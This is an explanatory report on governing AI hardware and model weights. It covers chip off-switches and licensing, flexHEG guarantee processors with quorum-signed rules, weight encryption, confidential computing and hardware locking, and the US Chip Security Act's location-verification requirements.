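In an April 2026 review, Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. Hardware off-switches, hardware-enforced licensing and on-chip metering are all rated "requires R&D". The H100 can already count its operations, but Ansari considers its counters a weak basis for enforcement because they are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging.

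The review gives its lowest rating, speculative, to schemes in which several parties must cryptographically approve a training run. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen when one of the parties does not respond. Requiring a quorum to sign licenses would raise much the same question, so the main protection for the issuer's key may be the least developed part of the system. Getting governments to agree on who signs and when is probably harder than the mathematics of multiple signatures.

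*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is too blunt because it also stops harmless work, and proposes slowing the chip by degrees instead.

If a manufacturer started developing the lock now, development would take 18 months to four years. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with such mechanisms would then need another four years to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. During that time, anyone who wanted to avoid the lock could use older chips without it.

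## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: a sealed module and shared control of the rules

A license that counts clock cycles can stop a chip, but it provides no way to distinguish a forbidden training run from a weather forecast. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a module that could sometimes make that distinction. The module would sit beside the AI chip, monitor its activity and block work that broke the rules, if the chip's owner or a group of states had configured it to. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are usually abbreviated to flexHEG. David Dalrymple, one of the paper's four authors, came up with the original concept, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

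### Two processors in one enclosure

A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small second computer called the *guarantee processor*. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can read the data and instructions going in and out. It can also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and sign statements about what the chip has done.

An owner could use the module only for verification, for example to prove to a foreign government that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. Alternatively, the module could enforce rules by blocking chip operations that would break them.

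Like a CIK, the guarantee processor is a separate component from the machine it controls, and a different organization could make it. But a CIK protects a phone because its user, who is on the issuer's side, takes it out and carries it away. The guarantee processor is sealed in because the machine's owner may want to break the rules. If it came out as easily as a CIK, the owner could study it at leisure or replace it with a counterfeit that approved everything.

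The seal also has to stop the holder from extracting the private key that the module uses for attestation.

### From a new rule to a refused operation

Suppose a group of states agrees that nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual steps of arithmetic). In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe, the rule would take effect roughly like this:

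1. Engineers write the rule into new firmware for the guarantee processor and publish the code.
2. Each state that approves the firmware signs it.
3. The chip's owner installs the update, which can arrive by any route, like an offline license.
4. The guarantee processor counts the valid signatures from authorized states, ignoring any second signature from the same state. If there are too few, it keeps the old rules.
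5. While the chip works, the guarantee processor keeps track of how many operations have gone into each result.
6. It lets the next operation go ahead if the total stays within the limit, and blocks the operation if not.
7. After a set period, perhaps three months, the firmware expires. The chip then stops until the owner installs a current version.

Without the last step, an owner who disliked a new rule could simply never install it.

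Keeping count is complicated because thousands of chips work on the same model and pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. If each chip kept only a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

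A developer might also stop at the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it again later as if it were fresh data. One remedy is to hold back unexplained data for three months. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would then need ten stages with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.)

Other rules are much harder to automate. A chip does the same calculations whether its user is searching a program for security flaws to repair or to exploit. The guarantee processor can enforce only rules about the computation, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of misuse depend on what people do with the result.

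### Adding the module to existing hardware

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions to AI chips:

| Option | What changes | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The manufacturer builds the guarantee processor into the chip or its circuit board | Hardest to tamper with | Takes years, and does nothing for existing chips |
| Retrofitted hardware | Somebody adds or replaces a component in the server | Works with existing chips | Easier to disconnect from the chip |
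| Firmware | The manufacturer reprograms a processor that is already there | Quick | Relies on existing security, and outsiders may find it hard to audit |
| Software | A program on the server's main processor records what the chips do | Quickest | Cannot stop the owner from running something else |

They estimate that the integrated version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old ones in leading AI development.

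Petrie and Aarne consider the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center, the most promising component for outsiders to modify. Amazon already substitutes its own cards in some Nvidia systems. But the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's large racks communicate over separate links that bypass the network card. A module on the card would have to read the chips' memory to learn what they were sending each other. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

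Ansari notes that nobody has estimated how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic had to go through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne do estimate how much computing power encryption would need, as a share of an H100's. Encrypting traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5 percent, traffic between neighboring chips about 3 percent, and traffic between the chip and its memory about 11 percent. They would like the whole system to add only 1 or 2 percent to costs, or perhaps 5 percent if the law required it. These figures are a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure, where its traffic can go unencrypted.

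*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an early prototype, then in progress, that used off-the-shelf parts, cost less than $5,000 per unit and did not aim to meet all the security requirements. The 2025 design goals include large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centers then being planned. That now looks unrealistic, since Ansari still rated the design "requires R&D" in April 2026. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay that draws on the flexHEG reports, proposes a three-year public program costing about $30 million. Even that program would end with a mature prototype that industry would need to develop further.

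### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof enclosures

The module needs a stronger enclosure for enforcement than for verification. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, since other governments can respond if inspectors find damage. Enforcement has to work even against an owner who breaks the rules openly, so the enclosure must disable the chip before the owner can disable the guarantee processor.

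Tamper evidence can come from seals and cameras, as in nuclear inspections. Petrie and Aarne think a project could have a basic version ready for data centers in one to three years. A stronger enclosure has sensors that run continuously, with a battery in case somebody cuts the power. If the sensors detect a break-in, the system erases the module's secrets and can destroy the chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

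This is an automatic form of zeroization. Accidentally zeroizing a STU-III meant loading new keys, but a false alarm in the strictest version of flexHEG would destroy an AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. That seems essential, since otherwise whoever controlled the updates might be able to destroy every chip at once.

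A sealed enclosure is also awkward to run in a data center:

- **Cooling.** A single Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts. Air or liquid has to carry the heat out, and each opening is a possible way in.
- **Repairs.** When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,000 H100s, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected stops to confirmed hardware problems. A technician who opened an enclosure to replace a part would look just like an attacker.

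One answer is a bigger enclosure with spare chips inside, so nobody has to open it after a failure. But an attacker who defeats one enclosure gets many chips.

As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne still thought states could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They could not estimate the cost per device, which matters a great deal if a state has to defeat thousands of them. They concluded that the security features in current AI servers would probably not withstand a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access.

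### Why inspections still matter

Because no enclosure is perfect, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want random inspections of chips in use as well as checks at the factory. For the factory, they suggest thoroughly testing perhaps one finished device in every thousand. The chance that the sample includes at least one of *n* compromised devices is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>:

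| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

This assumes that the testers can recognize a compromised device. If they can, testing a small sample is very effective against anyone who needs 10,000 unlocked chips, the scale that Petrie's off-switch also aims to prevent, but almost useless against someone who needs only one. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful AI model, although training a new model would take many devices.

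Inspectors in the field also need a list of who has which chips and where, or an owner could hide the altered ones. Even with a list, a government could claim that some chips had gone missing.

Such a list conflicts with the original idea of flexHEG. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) presents it as hardware security that owners can trust and that gives nobody a covert channel for surveillance. In Dalrymple's original version, the hardware would enforce the rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned the chips. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first, because it required almost flawless hardware and rules that a chip could check by itself.

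They expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. The first enclosures might rely heavily on ordinary locks, seals, sensors and security cameras. Early versions would probably also lack a built-in limit on what future updates could require. In the original design, that limit was meant to prevent a later government from turning the chips into a surveillance system.

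### Three signatures out of five

Even a perfect enclosure would only make the chip follow its current rules, so whoever can change the rules controls the chip. FlexHEG's main protection against a dishonest insider or pressure on one issuer is to require a quorum of states for rule changes, like the one Foster suggested for licenses.

Suppose five states each have a signing key, and an update is valid if any three of them sign it. A corrupt official who steals one state's key, or a foreign power that threatens one government, still needs two more signatures. Even two captured states cannot authorize an update.

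To see how much this could help, suppose each state has a 10 percent chance of being corrupted or coerced in a given year, independently of the others. A system with a single issuer would then fail with a probability of 10 percent. The chance that at least three of the five fail is

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0086,

or less than 1 percent. The 10 percent is made up, and close allies would not be independent.

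The quorum also lets any three of the five states stop every chip by refusing to sign. With only two signatures, no update is valid, so the current firmware expires and all the chips stop within about three months, including those in the two states that wanted to continue. If only two states refuse, the other three can carry on without them.

Aarne and Petrie would reduce this danger by treating new rules differently from extensions of the old ones. In their basic version, all the states must sign a new rule, but a smaller number can extend the current rules for another few months. With five states, the choice looks like this:

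| Signatures needed for an extension | Refusals that stop everyone | States needed to extend the old rules secretly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

If one signature is enough, no group of four can demand concessions from the fifth by refusing to sign. But a state could publicly agree to a strict new rule while secretly signing extensions of the old one for its own data centers. Attestation would show which rules a chip was running, though not for chips the state claimed to have lost.

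### Who could abuse the power to refuse

A majority could use its votes against a rival. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. They expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason, but a veto over extensions would let any one of them shut down everybody's chips.

The danger is greater if a state has secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips. It could refuse to sign anything, wait for its rivals' chips to stop, and keep running its own. Aarne and Petrie recognize that even the possibility of this one-sided failure might make enforcement unacceptable to important states.

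They use a simple model to ask when a state would break an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not, then defecting pays when

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* > 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.1, a state would need a 74 percent chance of winning to be tempted. With *W* = 2, it would need only 56 percent. A state whose rivals' chips were all locked might well have a better chance than either of these. Under a verification-only agreement, the rivals' chips would still work, so they could respond at once. This is one reason Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable.

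If each chip also needed its own license from the national government, officials could withhold licenses from a company they disliked.

Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They and Aarne and Petrie offer several replies:

- Modules that only verify claims would give governments no new power to stop anyone's work.
- Rule changes could require the consent of several major states.
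- A license from any one of several states could be enough, so they would all have to refuse before an owner's chips stopped.
- Chips could always fall back on a *baseline ruleset*, a permanent set of permitted uses such as computing on small clusters. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights.
- If governments come to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear technology, they will impose some kind of oversight anyway, and flexHEG could make it more private and less dependent on one country.

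The first reply is the strongest, but it gives up enforcement. Accepting a license from any one state protects owners against refusal, but it also brings back the original problem that one corrupt or coerced government could license anybody. The baseline ruleset would limit the damage from a shutdown, but the paper describes it as very hard to build, and nobody could force owners to install a fix if it had a loophole. The last reply is plausible about oversight in general, but governments could inspect data centers without gaining the power to turn them off.

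The other safeguard is openness. Anyone could study the design of the guarantee processor and the code for its rules, and owners could compile the firmware from the published code. Inspectors would check a sample of finished chips against the design, as with Petrie's off-switch. Rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. That would make it hard for one bloc to hide a back door that permitted forbidden work, but either bloc could stop the device by making its processor disagree.

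Open design and audits protect well against secret control, but much less against a quorum that abuses its power openly. If three of the five states sign an unfair rule, auditors can confirm that the signatures are genuine and the code works as described, but the chips will still enforce the rule.

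## Models that cannot run without a key

A cipher machine can't decrypt a message without the key, because the key is one of the two inputs to the calculation. An AI accelerator doesn't need a key to do arithmetic, since seven times eight is 56 whether or not the chip is licensed. A license check is an extra step before the multiplication, and a thief who removes it has a complete processor. This is true even of Petrie's off-switch, which puts thousands of checks inside the circuits that do the arithmetic. If a check stops a circuit from adding, an attacker who can rewire the circuit knows what to restore, because everybody knows how addition works. The lock's security therefore depends on how hard the circuits are to rewire.

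Chip designers can blur this distinction with *logic locking*, which adds gates to a circuit so that it works correctly only with the right key. For example, a gate might XOR a wire's value with one bit of the key, so that a wrong bit flips the value. Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu, in *Logic Locking for Random Forests*, apply this technique to hardware for a simple kind of machine learning model. Logic locking is meant to protect the design from others in the supply chain, such as a factory that might copy it. It is less useful against the holder of a finished chip, because the chip has to contain the key to work.

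A revoked STU-III also lost its partners, since the other phones refused its calls, whereas a cluster of stolen chips can work alone.

The comparison with a cipher machine is much closer if the lock is on the AI model instead of the chip. A trained model consists largely of *weights*, which are billions of numbers that its developer found through expensive training. Nobody can work out the weights from general knowledge, the way an engineer could work out what an adder does. If the weights are encrypted, a chip without the key can still multiply, but it doesn't have the right numbers.

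### Releasing the key to an approved machine

A chip needs readable weights to run a model, and the chip may belong to somebody the developer doesn't trust. According to Nvidia, the biggest risk for model developers is that the owner of the machines will steal the weights.

The commercial solution is *confidential computing*, in which a processor blocks the rest of the machine from accessing part of its memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes hardware firewalls around a region of the GPU's memory that block even the machine's operating system and the cloud company's administrators. This became possible on GPUs only in 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

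Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE, decides whether to release a key. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes a similar sequence. In outline:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them to the customer.
2. The customer starts the approved software in protected memory.
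3. The software asks a *key broker*, a server that can release the model's key, for a nonce, a number used only once.
4. The processor, and the GPU if the developer requires it, produce an attestation that includes the nonce, a temporary public key and a *measurement* of the software, which is a short number computed from its code. Changing the code changes the measurement.
5. The broker checks that the signatures come from genuine hardware that nobody has revoked, that the attestation is fresh and that the measurement is on the approved list.
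6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only that running copy of the software can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
7. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

When the machine is off, it contains encrypted weights and no key, much like a STU-III whose CIK has been removed. The phone's user carried the CIK, but the model's key stays with a broker that the customer need not control. A customer who wants to break the rules therefore can't just leave the key plugged in, as a phone user could.

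A legitimate software update also changes the measurement, so the model will not start again until the developer approves the new version. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* therefore treats the decision to release the key as one that has to keep working through updates.

#### Systems already in use

This kind of lock is already on sale, unlike licenses for AI chips. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies using it to protect model weights on customers' premises, and Deepgram and Fortanix use it for voice models. In April 2026 Nvidia announced a preview of Google's Gemini models on Blackwell GPUs at customers' own sites. Google Cloud says the product that hosts them also comes in a version with no outside connection. A site using that version presumably needs a key broker inside the building, which puts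 the key closer to the people it is meant to restrain.

In October 2026 Nvidia extended the system to dedicated servers that developers of leading models rent from other companies (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). One planned user is the Canadian developer Cohere, for a service called Model Vault. Cohere's interest is largely in protecting its customers' data rather than its model. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that the service is supposed to keep that data private even from Cohere.

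Nvidia says that protected systems run at up to 98 percent of the speed of unprotected ones. That is the seller's best case, but even a somewhat larger slowdown would be worth accepting to protect a model that was very expensive to train. Commercial demand probably explains why this lock exists and the license lock doesn't. A cloud company can win a developer's business by accepting the restriction, but a chip owner gains nothing by accepting a license requirement, and the chip might stop working.

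The Weight Custody Manifest is at an earlier stage. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, so its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but not the security of any chip.

### Tying a model to particular hardware

Some researchers have tried to build the lock into the model's weights. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) trained a neural network to depend on a secret key held in trusted hardware. Anyone could download the model from a public site, but it would work properly only on hardware with the key.

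*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024), from Cambridge, Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, compares several locking methods that need no special security hardware. In the paper's terms, a lock is *soft* if the model still runs on the wrong hardware, but badly or slowly, and *hard* if the model does no better there than random guessing.

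#### Soft locks

Soft locks exploit the shortcuts that chips use to run models cheaply. *Pruning* sets many weights to zero, and some chips have circuits that skip the zeros. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, in formats that differ from chip to chip. The researchers trained models to work in one format and fail in another by minimizing

error in the authorized format + (5 − error in the unauthorized format)<sup>2</sup>.

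A model with an error of 0.2 in both formats would score 0.2 + 4.8<sup>2</sup> = 23.24. If its error in the unauthorized format rose to 5, it would score only 0.2, so training pushes it that way. (For a choice among ten categories, random guessing gives an error of about 2.3 on this scale, so 5 is worse than guessing.)

They tested the pruning lock on four models, three for images and one for language, and the quantization lock on two of the image models. These are some of the results:

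| Model and task | Unauthorized change | Accuracy in authorized format | Effect of lock on that accuracy | Accuracy after unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, photos in 10 categories | Prune 25% of weights | 93% | None | 10% |
| ResNet50, 102 kinds of flower | Prune 5% | 76% | 10 points worse | 2% |
| BERT, recognizing paraphrases | Prune 5% | 84% | 2 points better | 69% |
| ResNet18, images | 16-bit numbers to 8-bit integers | 90% | 2 points better | 28% |
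| ResNet18, images | 8-bit integers to another 8-bit format | 47% | 41 points worse | 41% |

The first lock is close to ideal, since guessing would also achieve ten percent. The last lock failed because it ruined the model for authorized users and made little further difference to anyone else.

These figures are weaker evidence about unauthorized hardware than they seem. Clifford and colleagues did all the soft-lock training on V100 GPUs and simulated a change of chip by changing the model's format. A thief whose chip lacks the authorized format can imitate it in software and keep the full accuracy. In a test with a language model of 2.7 billion weights, this roughly halved the speed. That slowdown might make a stolen model unattractive on a phone, but it would hardly discourage a government that had stolen a leading model.

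An attacker can also try to remove the lock by training the model further. For image models locked against 50 percent pruning, about five passes through the training data recovered most of the accuracy. Models locked against lighter pruning did not fully recover. Adding random noise to the weights took much less computation, but it worked well on some locks and hardly at all on others.

#### Hard locks

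A hard lock encrypts or scrambles the weights with a key derived from a "fingerprint" of the chip. The chip measures its own fingerprint when it loads the model, so nobody has to send it a key. Clifford and colleagues consider three kinds:

- **Clock.** The number of clock cycles the GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. GPUs with the same underlying design can share a fingerprint, as the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 do.
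- **Rounding errors.** The tiny errors a chip makes in a long calculation. These were the same for GPUs of one model but changed with the software version, so an ordinary update could lock out a legitimate user.
- **Memory.** The pattern of 0s and 1s in a chip's memory when it powers on, which can identify an individual chip. A 2025 poster by Clifford and colleagues notes that this needs firmware support that is currently missing.

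On a small image model, all three tested ways of transforming the weights left accuracy at 95.4 percent with the right fingerprint and reduced it to 10 percent with a wrong one. The transformation took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time when the model loaded, and none after that. This time should grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need up to about 75 hours of processor time to load, although many processors could share the work and the test code was not optimized.

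How hard the lock is to break depends mostly on the length of the fingerprint. The clock fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. The reported cost per guess implies these times for trying them all on one processor:

| How the lock transforms the weights | Time to try every 20-bit fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption | 4 days |
| Encryption that makes wrong guesses look plausible | 16 days |
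| Shuffling the weights | 33 days |

The second and third methods would have a bigger advantage with a large model. Incorrectly decrypted weights look statistically like real ones, so an attacker has to run the model to test each guess. But the attacker could avoid guessing by buying a GPU of the right type. The memory fingerprint has more than 256 bits, which is far too many to guess.

Clifford and colleagues say that none of their mechanisms provides security alone, and that none is meant to stop an attacker who has physical access to the authorized hardware. Unlike a CIK, which is separate from the device, hard locking makes the device itself the key, so whoever takes the chip and the locked file has everything needed to run the model.

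*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead describes locked models that are unusable unless the user inserts a secret trigger into each input image. The trigger can be kept separate from the chip, but anyone who learns it can presumably reuse it, as with a password.

### Where the key sits and who can release it

For encrypted weights, the answer depends on how the parties divide the work. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the main roles like this:

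| Party | Controls | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The encrypted weights and the conditions for releasing the key | Access to the customer's systems and stored data |
| Key-release authority | The checks and the system that stores the keys | Administrative control of the machines |
| Operator of the machines | Power, network and launching the software | The key or readable weights |
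| Customer | What data goes in and which logs to keep | The key or readable weights |

The developer decides which machines qualify, and the key-release authority carries out the decision. One organization could do both jobs, and the company that supplies the confidential-computing software may also run the release service. As with the STU-III's custodians, dividing the duties provides a check on insiders only if different people perform them.

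The encrypted file is safe to copy, and an intercepted reply from the broker is useless to any other machine. The danger is that someone extracts the private key a chip uses to sign its attestations. Pogorelec points out that the broker then can't tell the attacker's requests from genuine ones, because both have valid signatures. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and Nvidia's threat model explicitly excludes such attacks.

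Compromised chips are a harder problem for models than for licenses. A thief may need only one to steal a model's weights, and can then copy the weights to any number of other chips.

As with licenses, coercing a data center's staff would not yield a key, because they have none to reveal. A better target would be the developer, who could approve another machine, or the administrator of the key-release service. A government could order either of them to release a key, or to refuse one to a customer the government disliked. The Weight Custody Manifest also allows the developer to withdraw access later. The operator can always stop a model without a key by switching off the power.

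**Insiders.** A dishonest key-release administrator can defeat the arrangement, and Nvidia lists this among the risks it does not cover. A flaw in the approved software could also expose the weights after their release. The developer's employees may not need to attack the broker if they can reach a readable copy of the weights where the company trains its models. John Walker similarly copied cipher keys before anyone loaded them into a machine.

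Once an insider has the decrypted weights, the weights will run on any suitable chip without contacting the broker. The developer can change the key on every encrypted copy, but that does not affect the decrypted one. Nor can the developer disable the stolen model with anything like the compromised key list, which could make a stolen telephone useless for calling officials. A soft lock would remain, because it is part of the weights, but the thief could accept the slower speed or try to remove the lock with further training.

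The underlying weakness is that the chip needs readable weights. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In 2024 Clifford and colleagues considered it impractical for wide adoption, and it is still slow. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, announced a system that runs a model with 8 billion weights on encrypted data at two tokens (word fragments) per second. The system is meant to hide the user's prompt and the answer from the operator. It didn't need to hide the weights, because the model is Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public.

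### The same chip can run another model

A customer who is refused a key still has a working accelerator and can use it to run a public model or train a new one. Training starts from random weights and produces the valuable ones as it goes, so there is no secret to withhold at the start.

This isn't a problem for a developer who only wants to prevent theft. For a government trying to stop smuggled chips or a dangerous training run, encrypted weights help only if the danger comes from a specific model that already exists and has not leaked. Otherwise, the government still needs a lock on the chip.

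CNAS argues that research into protecting models is directly relevant to governing chips, because the attackers are much the same. AI developers also have a commercial reason to pay for hardware that is difficult for its owner to tamper with, a reason that chip licenses alone have so far not provided.

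## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over kill switches

Congress is close to requiring security mechanisms for exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department demand evidence that chips sold abroad have not been smuggled. The mechanisms would not lock the chips, so a chip that failed the check would keep working.

In May 2025 Bill Foster, the congressman who has described chips with six-month licenses, was planning a bill to track chips after sale and stop them from booting if they were not properly licensed under the export rules. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) noted that blocking unlicensed chips would be technically harder than tracking them. Ten days later, four Republicans and four Democrats, including Foster, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House, 2025). As Reuters reported that day, the bill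 would require makers to equip chips with location-verification technology before export. It would not require chips to refuse to start without a license.

### What the bill would require

The bill has since become more flexible about location too. A U.S. House text from August 2025 still required a mechanism "that permits location verification". In June 2026, the bill's main sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, offered the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would require a mechanism that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". Those destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that the Secretary of Commerce adds.

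The June text defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". It lists these options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps them under secure control, or from another organization the Secretary considers reliable
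- location signals between the chip and a trusted server
- anything else that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted

("Attestation" here means a statement by an organization, not one signed by a chip.)

An in-person inspection would therefore count as a chip security mechanism. All the options produce evidence about where a chip is, but none controls whether it is allowed to run. The Secretary would choose among them and could set different rules for different regions and companies.

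The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft regulations |
| 1 year | Commerce issues the final rule, and exported chips need a mechanism |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Commerce reports on whether the mechanisms should be stronger |
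| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Commerce may require stronger mechanisms |

The first stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive four years after the law. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes these long deadlines. He or she also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Both complaints are fair, although the deadlines are upper limits and the Act would let Commerce order surprise inspections.

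If a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, Commerce could require a report to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. Officials could then investigate, but the chip would keep running in the meantime.

#### The clause on kill switches

The June text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places. The text also does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

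The clause is weaker than a ban, because a law that does not require kill switches could still leave the Secretary free to choose one, and the bill preserves Commerce's powers under other laws. The later assessments must consider ways of preventing tampering and may consider ways of preventing "unauthorized use". A nervous foreign customer could read these provisions as the first step toward a lock, but a court might well be less suspicious, because the clause makes it fairly clear that Congress did not have kill switches in mind.

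The requirements do not apply to chips in the United States, so the bill would not help with the emergency shutdown that Petrie imagines.

### From committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, which produces no count. The committee's own announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), gives no total. Both reports could be right, since House committees often take a voice vote and hold a recorded one later the same day.

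Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, another sponsor, said the bill would implement location verification and deny adversaries computing power. The bill would deny them computing power only if officials acted on the results of the location checks.

By July, lawmakers were moving to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defense bill the full House had passed with the Senate committee's version.

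On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes this as the last approval the negotiators needed. One of the other two measures would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. As of December 4, the final text was still to come, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law and its wording could change.

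### Timing a signal

Ping-based location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the landmark times the round trip. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

300 × 2 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometers.

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but could not make it look closer, because no signal is faster than light. (Signals in real networks are slower, so a chip is usually well inside the limit.)

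This locates whatever machine signed the reply. If someone extracted the chip's private key, a different machine in a permitted country could sign the reply instead.

Location verification has limits even when the response hasn't been faked. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. It can't reliably distinguish neighboring data centers. It also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia would pass the check.

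CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. CSET prefers location signals, with physical inspections to follow up the leads they produce. Signals are more robust than inventories or video inspections, and cheaper than physical inspections as the number of chips grows. CSET concludes that the system would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

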